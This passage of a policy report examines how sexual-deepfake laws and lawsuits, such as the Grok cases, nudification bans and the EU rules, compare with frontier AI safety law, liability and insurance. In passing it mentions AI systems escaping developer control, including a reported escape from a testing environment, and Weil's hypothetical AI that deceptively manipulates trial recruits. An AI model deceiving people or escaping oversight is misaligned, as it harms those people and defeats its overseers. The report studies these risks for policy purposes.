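- A law requiring chatbots to respond safely when a child mentions suicide would survive under the order's wording, but perhaps not under the framework's, because it applies only to AI.
- A ban on nudification tools would be at greater risk, since protecting adults is not child safety and the company could say that the state was punishing it for what users did.
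- A law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans would fall outside the exception and could count as regulating AI development.

Kraus thinks the framework threatens SB 53's safety plans more than its incident reports, because many of the reports concern models already in use.

The clause on third parties could also affect the Grok lawsuits. xAI already blames its users, and the clause, if Congress adopted it, would strengthen that argument in cases under state law. How much it helped xAI would depend largely on whether courts treated missing safeguards as the company's own failure. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, expects a specific duty to survive more easily than a duty to keep monitoring users and adapting the safeguards. An example of a specific duty is California's requirement that companion chatbots have a plan for users in crisis. State legislators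 might then write narrower laws so that they survive. Narrow laws would suit sexual deepfakes better than frontier models, whose dangers are harder to list in advance.

### The bills in Congress

The White House's framework binds nobody unless Congress enacts it. Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, is much more demanding. According to Crossan and colleagues, the 291-page draft combines duties to protect children from chatbots with product liability, content provenance and evaluations of advanced AI. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that it would also repeal Section 230. Kraus says the bill would preserve state child-safety laws that protect minors better than it does.

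This draft comes closest to putting child protection and frontier safety in a single law, but that does not show that one supplied the rules for the other. A duty of care, for example, requires reasonable precautions against harming others. Courts have applied it to activities as different as driving and medicine, so its presence in an AI bill is little evidence of the bill's origins.

In June 2026 the White House negotiated with senators over a package that would have blocked state AI regulation for three years in return for the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age checks, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The attempt failed, but it would have given federal protection to children and to people whose likeness AI had copied, while removing much of the states' power over AI in general.

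A House draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years but let them keep their laws on its use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a document from one sponsor's office saying that the bill would preempt California's law on training-data summaries and part of its watermarking law. The bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A version of the Roll Call story on ArcaMax noted that the bill did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

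Most laws against sexual deepfakes would probably survive such a bill because they regulate how AI is used. Federal duties would replace frontier laws in their current form. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require the largest developers to have safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. It would also set a single national standard for reporting catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). One sponsor, Erin Houchin, argued for the bill by pointing out that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing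 environment. None of the six sponsors quoted in the announcement mentioned sexual deepfakes.

Two later proposals would also override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws after safety advocates objected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

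None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced. The Senate has passed a narrower bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue people who knowingly make or distribute them. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) dates that vote to January 13, during the Grok scandal. As with the Take It Down Act, senators can agree more easily on remedies against individual abusers than on duties for AI companies.

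### Three state laws for frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates large developers of frontier models. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Grok's sexualised images affected far more than 50 people but did not threaten this kind of harm, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 while its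 chatbot made such images of strangers on request.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028.

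These laws are based on the company's own account of its risks, as are the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, whereas the nudification bans prohibit a kind of image.

### Where frameworks, incident reports and audits came from

AI companies published safety frameworks before any state required them. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish such plans. SB 53 then made publishing them a legal duty.

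Incident reports and audits were already in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, four months before Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener expanded SB 53 to reflect these recommendations, and the statute's opening findings cite the group.

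The later laws drew on the earlier ones. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York said the RAISE Act built on California's framework. The 72-hour deadline probably has an older source in data-protection and cybersecurity law, since the EU's GDPR has long given companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Independent audits are routine in finance, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them of very large platforms. That act covers illegal content of every kind, so any rules borrowed from it would not come specifically from sexual-imagery law.

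Comparisons between frontier laws support the same conclusion, though less directly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the state bills with the EU's AI Act and the companies' voluntary frameworks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists cybersecurity, fraud and whistleblower protection among the subjects of older bills whose text the House draft reused. Reused text proves copying in a way that shared concepts do not, and the subjects DLA Piper names do not include sexual imagery.

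Sexual-imagery law contains one similar duty. American online services must report the CSAM they find to a national clearinghouse, a requirement Congress first imposed in 1998. But those reports describe a crime, usually by a user, and help the police find offenders and victims, while a frontier incident report describes a failure of the model or the company's controls so that officials can understand the danger. Regulators also use reporting duties for aircraft faults and side effects of medicines, and nothing in the history of SB 53 suggests that its duty came from CSAM law.

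The governors of California and New York signed their states' laws before Grok's image editing opened to everyone, so the Grok scandal could not have been a source for them. Illinois acted afterwards, but its main addition, the annual audit, had appeared in SB 1047 two years earlier.

### Access before release and the export controls

The federal government's most forceful action on who may distribute a model was also not based on sexual deepfake laws. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement.

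On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the resulting system works like licensing. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its best models for 19 days have a strong reason to treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

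Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology for national security reasons. The closest precedent for applying them to frontier models is the 1990s dispute over Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, when publishing software online counted as exporting it. Frontier models are also software with users around the world, and officials again feared what foreigners might do with them. The Bernstein dispute did not involve pornography or child protection.

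The Commerce Department removed a general-purpose model from the market without a new statute, in a field where courts usually defer to the government. No American law on sexual deepfakes has had that effect. The department's approach is also harder for outsiders to examine than a published law. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

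Rules on sexual deepfakes could still affect these reviews through the First Amendment. If a court in xAI's Minnesota case held that the Constitution protects an AI company's output as speech, a developer could cite the decision to challenge a government delay of a release. The government would answer that it was restricting a dangerous capability, not a message. Minnesota makes a similar argument, which the Justice Department opposes.

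### The FTC and the safety promises of AI companies

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as part of an investigation that had begun that summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

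The agency is using the power over unfair and deceptive business practices that Congress gave it in 1938. A company deceives consumers if it makes a misleading claim that affects their choices, for example by advertising a safeguard that does not work. Even without deception, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh the harm. The agency could therefore examine both what a developer promises about safety and how it builds and releases its models. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

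The state suits over Grok rely on similar laws, but there is little evidence that the subpoenas are an extension of the fight over deepfakes. Oregon and Virginia sued after the FTC had confirmed its investigation, and the subpoenas reportedly concern safety incidents and privacy. The FTC also enforces the Take It Down Act, but it did not need that act to investigate a frontier developer. More likely, state and federal officials used the same kind of long-standing law because it applies to any product advertised as safe.

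A ruling that held xAI to its "zero tolerance" policy would help the FTC argue that safety claims are enforceable promises. An FTC case against a frontier developer would help the states make the same argument against xAI. The FTC could also weaken state AI laws, because under Trump's order its chairman is to explain when the federal ban on deception displaces state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

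Courts have also applied ordinary law to AI without relying on deepfake cases. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won under ordinary libel law and never invoked Section 230, according to Tran. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) explains that the judge in *Garcia*, the Florida chatbot case, let the mother sue Google as well because it had supplied the chatbot company with essential computing infrastructure. That ruling came seven months before California's law on suppliers to nudification sites took effect, so supplier liability for AI was already developing outside sexual-imagery law.

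### The cases side by side

The last column of the table rates the evidence that each rule has carried over beyond sexual imagery.

| Case | Rule | Route by which it could spread | Where it has spread | Evidence of carrying over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' suits over Grok | An AI company may be liable for images its model makes | Court rulings on Section 230 and product design | Nowhere yet | None yet |
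| State suits over Grok | Claims about safeguards must be true | Court rulings on consumer law | The FTC is investigating frontier developers under similar law | Weak; no known link |
| Florida chatbot ruling | A company answers for an app's design, apart from users' messages | Court reasoning | From a dating app to an AI chatbot | Moderate; an early ruling that drew on other cases too |
| Texas age checks | Sites must check ages if over a third of their material is sexual | Copied wording | From pornographic sites to social media | Strong for copying, but the rule still covers only sexual material |
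| Take It Down Act | Platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours | Copied wording and FTC enforcement | The NO FAKES Act would cover all realistic replicas | Weak; the bill is older and follows copyright law |
| Minnesota's ban | Companies may not let users nudify people | A ruling on whether AI output is speech | Nowhere; a court has suspended enforcement | None yet |
| EU nudification ban | AI systems need adequate safeguards against sexual deepfakes | New entries in the AI Act's list of bans | Nowhere outside sexual abuse | None yet |
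| EU case against X | Large platforms must assess risky AI features before launch | A decision under a general law | No decision yet | None yet |
| Britain's testing defence | Approved testers may generate illegal material | Ministers can add crimes to the list | Nowhere; not yet operating | None yet |
| California's supplier rule | Suppliers must drop nudification services after a valid notice | Copied wording | No known copy | None |
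| Civitai's ban | No models or images of real people | Pressure from payment firms | From sexual content to every image of a real person | Strong, but confined to one website |
| Provenance laws | AI content must carry labels or hidden marks | General from the start | The EU, California, China and India | Weak; officials were mainly concerned with deception |
| Child-safety exception | States may keep protecting children from AI | Political bargains | The 2025 compromise, Trump's order and the White House's framework | Strong that the exception recurs, weak that it has shaped frontier rules |

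The new statutes all define their scope as sexual imagery, so another legislature or minister would have to act before they covered anything else. The cases most likely to affect other AI systems rely on older general law, such as product liability, consumer protection or Section 230. These cases arise from sexual deepfakes, but a judge can decide them without a rule specific to sexual imagery.

An appeals court's ruling on Section 230 or the First Amendment could affect other kinds of AI output at once, whereas the EU's ban will extend to other outputs only if legislators decide to forbid them. Payment firms got Civitai to change its rules without a court ruling or a new law.

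The cases also place the main responsibility on different parties. Britain focuses on people who build or supply tools for abuse, while the EU judges providers on whether their safeguards were adequate. American victims are trying to hold the AI company liable under laws written before it existed. The frontier laws are closest to the EU's approach because they also call for developers to manage risks before anyone is harmed. But SB 53 lets developers write their own safety plans, while the EU's ban specifies what the safeguards must achieve.

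## Whether this path is good or bad for AI safety

Laws on sexual deepfakes help wider AI safety most if they establish that developers must guard against misuse they can foresee. They offer much less protection against a catastrophe, because no company can pay for damage far beyond its assets. A broad deepfake law could also do harm if a court struck it down, because the ruling might set a precedent against later safety laws.

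### Arguments for starting with sexual deepfakes

*Deepfake Liability*, by the legal scholars Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), argues that courts should hold AI developers liable because suing users or platforms does not work. Victims often cannot identify the user, who usually has too little money to compensate them anyway, and Section 230 protects the platforms. Developers know about the abuse, profit from the tools and can change the design. The paper compares releasing a generator without safeguards to leaving a loaded gun in a playground, where whoever left the gun is liable if a child fires it.

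If courts accepted this reasoning, victims of AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks could use it too. But the precedent might not help much with frontier models. Virginia alleges that Grok's owners "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). A ruling against a company that did this would give other developers a reason to adopt the standard safeguards. It would not settle whether a developer is liable when it takes every standard precaution and they aren't enough, which is the harder problem with advanced AI.

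Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also expect safeguards against sexual deepfakes to reduce other abuse. For example, a watermark that helps police trace a fake nude could also help viewers recognise a fake video of a politician. They want the safeguards to create "friction", small obstacles that put off casual users, and don't expect to stop everyone. That should prevent many sexual deepfakes, since four-fifths of the users in the Delft study of Grok appeared only once. Friction is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a single success could be disastrous.

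Bills against sexual deepfakes also win votes easily. Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 for the nudification ban, according to *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's SB 1047, which dealt with more abstract dangers from frontier models, was vetoed. But few legislators want to criticise the details of a popular bill. Masnick and the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota both found serious faults in the Minnesota act, and an appeals court has suspended it. Support for victims can still help other safety laws indirectly. Concern for children, for example, helped defeat the 2025 moratorium.

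### Arguments against

Many deepfake rules apply only once someone has made or published an image. They do not address what a frontier model can do or whether its operators can control it. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung make a related argument about tort law, which covers civil claims for injuries. According to Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, they consider it mostly a "gap-filler" until regulators write rules for frontier AI.

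Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, disagrees. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that neither governments nor companies yet know which steps would make advanced AI safe. A fixed list of precautions could therefore be wrong, but liability gives companies a reason to keep looking for better ones, or to delay a release until they have them.

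The objection about timing is also weaker against the EU's ban, which requires safeguards before a company offers a system. But the ban covers only sexual imagery, so a model that could escape its developer's control might still meet all the ban's requirements.

Another danger is that a broad law will lose in court. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) recalled that a court had blocked much of a California law on deceptive election material in 2025. The guest thought Minnesota had a stronger case, because the First Amendment protects political speech more firmly than intimate images. That is a fair point about the law's subject, but it doesn't address the law's drafting. If the Eighth Circuit held that the Constitution protects AI output in general, federal trial judges in seven states would have to follow that ruling in cases about other dangerous outputs. A ruling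 against the law only because it lacks a consent exception would do far less damage.

Liability may also favour large companies. Jess Miers, who argued for giving AI developers immunity, warned that smaller developers could least afford the lawsuits. Insurance may not help them, because insurers are withdrawing from AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

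An exemption for small companies would be a poor solution, since a small nudification site can harm thousands of people. A duty to take reasonable precautions is better, because a court can consider what each precaution costs. Wealthy companies can also have poor filters, as the Grok episode showed.

### How the harms differ

| Harm | Frequency | Reversibility | Victims per incident | Ease of proof |
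|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake | Very common | Platforms can delete copies, but nobody can recall an image that has spread | Usually one | Easy to show the injury, harder to identify the maker |
| Deceptive political deepfake | Common | Corrections may help, but rarely change an election result | The person shown and possibly many voters | Hard to show that it changed votes |
| Mass-casualty attack with AI's help | No known case | Deaths are permanent; some damage is repairable | Thousands or more | Easy to show the injury, hard to show how much the AI contributed |
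| Loss of control over a frontier model | Small incidents in testing, no known catastrophe | Possibly permanent | Possibly everyone | Hard, because the company holds most of the evidence |

Sexual deepfakes are common, which is terrible for victims but makes the law easier to improve. Courts will see many cases, and legislators can correct a rule that fails. Legislators cannot develop rules against engineered pandemics this way, because it would mean waiting for several pandemics to happen.

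Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think courts will probably not recognise a duty to prevent "harm to democracy", because no particular person suffers it. The victims of a cyberattack on a hospital would be easier to identify, so a precedent from sexual deepfakes would help them more than it would help misled voters.

### When the damage exceeds a company's assets

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, has no insurance, and releases a model that could cause $1 trillion of harm. However much the court awards, the company can lose at most $10 billion, or 1 percent of the harm.

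This changes which precautions are worth buying. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. A $100 million safeguard that removes the risk would save society ten times its price but save the company only a tenth of it.

Sexual deepfakes rarely raise this problem for a large developer. Even if 10,000 victims each won $250,000, the maximum statutory award under California's law on nudification services, the company in the example would owe $2.5 billion. It could pay that, so it would have a reason to prevent each additional image.

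*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether AI companies could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, while OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money.

A liability of $1 trillion would be 50 times the amount Trout considered. It would exceed the net assets of even the largest companies, which Trout put in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

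### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He would start by treating the training and release of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous activities, which are already subject to strict liability. Under this rule, someone who blasts rock with dynamite is liable if debris hits a neighbour, even if they took reasonable care.

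Weil would then add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, he imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a drug trial. When it struggles to find volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. He would also charge for the danger the case revealed, because a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

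To calculate the extra damages, a court would estimate the risks the company took by releasing the system. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a system with a 0.01 percent chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001 percent chance of wiping out humanity. With 8 billion people alive, the first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, the total comes to $81 billion. Courts would spread this sum over the smaller injuries that people could sue for. If the system was likely to cause 100 of these, the extra damages would average $810 million per injury.

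Weil would make the company pay a larger extra amount where preventing the smaller injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The company would therefore pay little or nothing extra for a typical sexual deepfake, because a filter for nude images does almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Lawsuits by Grok's victims could establish that developers are liable for misuse, but they are a poor basis for this part of Weil's plan.

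According to the Berkman Klein Center, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with higher requirements for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer could demand better safeguards or charge more for a risky release. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's frontier AI experts that insurance probably would not work without liability, because insurance alone would not make companies pay for the harm they cause.

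### Objections to the proposal

Current American law would prevent much of this plan. Weil acknowledges that punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Juries would also have to estimate the risk of extinction, on which experts disagree widely. Weil replies that individual juries can be wrong as long as their errors are not biased in one direction. That answer is good only if there are many cases, because the errors in a few may not cancel out.

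The plan also depends on warning shots, smaller injuries that reveal a larger danger. Weil calculates that if 1,000 of them occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the most that insurers will cover. He believes that insurers will cover about $10 billion, so the limit would be $10 trillion. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, the limit would fall to $100 billion. In that case, he says, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

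Trout had similarly objected in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that smaller harms linked to uninsurable risks might be hard to find. Companies might also learn to prevent these harms without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepted this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* on the forum LessWrong. He proposed concentrating the damages on injuries closely linked to the larger risk. This would help only if courts could recognise the link, which even specialists may find difficult.

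Insurance can make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout thinks insurers could more than offset this effect for catastrophic AI risks by monitoring developers and funding safety research, but only if governments intervene. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore favours a narrow insurance requirement that leads the main developers to insure each other through a mutual, a company they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

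Others would change liability itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that AI risks would be easier to insure if the law limited or banned punitive damages, which is the opposite of what Weil wants. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld warns that strict liability could raise insurance costs for the people it is meant to protect. That concern matters most for everyday accidents, where customers may pay through higher prices. For catastrophic risks, the bigger problem is still that nobody can collect damages from a bankrupt company.

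### What xAI's reports show about building capacity

Vergnolle called Grok a "make-or-break" test of the EU's ability to enforce its rules on platforms. One might similarly hope that companies and officials will learn from sexual deepfakes how to handle other AI dangers. American reports of child exploitation can help test that hope, because online services have had to send them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) for decades.

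xAI says it made 73,604 reports to the center in 2026 and suspended 52,222 accounts, and that this led to at least 244 arrests, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The Riverfront Times found the same figures in the company's lawsuit against one of its users. They amount to about one arrest for every 300 reports. This ratio is a poor measure of quality, because investigations take time and several reports can concern the same person.

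The center told Congress that more than 90 percent of xAI's reports for 2025 were at first useless to investigators because they contained too little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). That figure does not apply to the 73,604 reports from 2026, and xAI later resubmitted the 2025 reports with more information. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, repeated the figure as if it described xAI's reports in general.

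Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley that the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by January 10 and that every report from 2026 contained the improved data. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, the center confirmed in August that most of xAI's reports now included a location, and that they included the user's prompts where relevant.

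xAI did get better at reporting, but the legal duty to report was not enough to make it do so. The center had to meet xAI's staff and then complain to X Corp., the sister company, before xAI resubmitted the old reports. One reason is that the law does not specify what a report must contain, as Grassley pointed out by quoting the center. The senator credits his own inquiry with the improvement, but he opened it in April, three months after xAI's main correction.

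Amazon is a better example of what his inquiry achieved. Amazon's AI services submitted about 1.1 million reports in 2025, and none contained enough information for investigators to act on. After Grassley wrote to Amazon, it had people review the reports and found that 99.6 percent were false alarms and only 4,376 concerned confirmed CSAM, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

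Most of the 1.5 million reports that the center linked to generative AI in 2025 came from Amazon, so the total greatly exaggerates the problem. Just over 7,000 reports said that users had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM, and about 30,000 concerned attempts to make it by uploading a file and writing a prompt.

xAI's totals are also hard to compare. In April it said it had already submitted more than 127,000 reports in 2026, far more than the 73,604 in its later court filing. The resubmitted reports may explain part of the difference. OpenAI, for example, counts supplementary reports in its total and may submit several about the same user or item.

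### Incident reports from frontier developers

Frontier AI laws in California and New York set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. Deadlines get reports to officials sooner but do not ensure that officials can use them. To judge whether other models have the same fault, officials would need to know which model was involved, what it did, which safeguards failed and whether the company could reproduce the failure. A developer may not know all this within 72 hours, so a short initial warning followed by a fuller report would work better than a single rushed report.

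The agency that receives the reports also needs technical staff and the power to demand corrections. NCMEC noticed the gaps in xAI's reports because it tried to use them. A government office that only stored frontier AI reports might not notice what was missing until after a disaster.

Companies also need to keep records that investigators can use. An Amazon representative told the center that Amazon's systems deliberately did not collect or keep information about the content or the user. That can protect privacy, but it leaves little to investigate. Frontier developers could keep detailed records of serious failures without storing every conversation for years.

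When a developer reports a frontier AI incident, it may be reporting its own mistake, so it has more reason to leave out embarrassing details than when it reports a user. Frontier incidents should also be much rarer, so officials could investigate each one and tolerate a higher share of false alarms.

### Making deepfake laws more useful for wider safety

Legislators could do several things in the next deepfake law to make it more useful for AI safety in general:

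- They could require reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse instead of punishing a company for every forbidden image. Courts could apply similar reasoning to fraud or cyberattacks, and a small developer with good filters would not face ruin because one user got past them.
- They could include a consent exception and a severability clause, which lets a court remove an invalid part of a law and keep the rest, as the Supreme Court did in *Reno*. Both would reduce the damage from a constitutional challenge.
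- They could authorise approved testers to look for sexual imagery and other listed dangers before a release. This would answer part of the objection that deepfake law acts too late.
- They could specify what companies must report, and have the agency publish how many reports investigators could use. The experience with xAI and Amazon suggests that raw totals reward quantity over quality.
- They could pay for filters and tests that small developers can use free of charge, so that safety rules do not favour companies that can afford to build their own.
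- They could state that following the law does not protect a company from other injury claims. Weil wants such a clause in any AI safety regulation, because judges might otherwise decide that the regulation had replaced liability.
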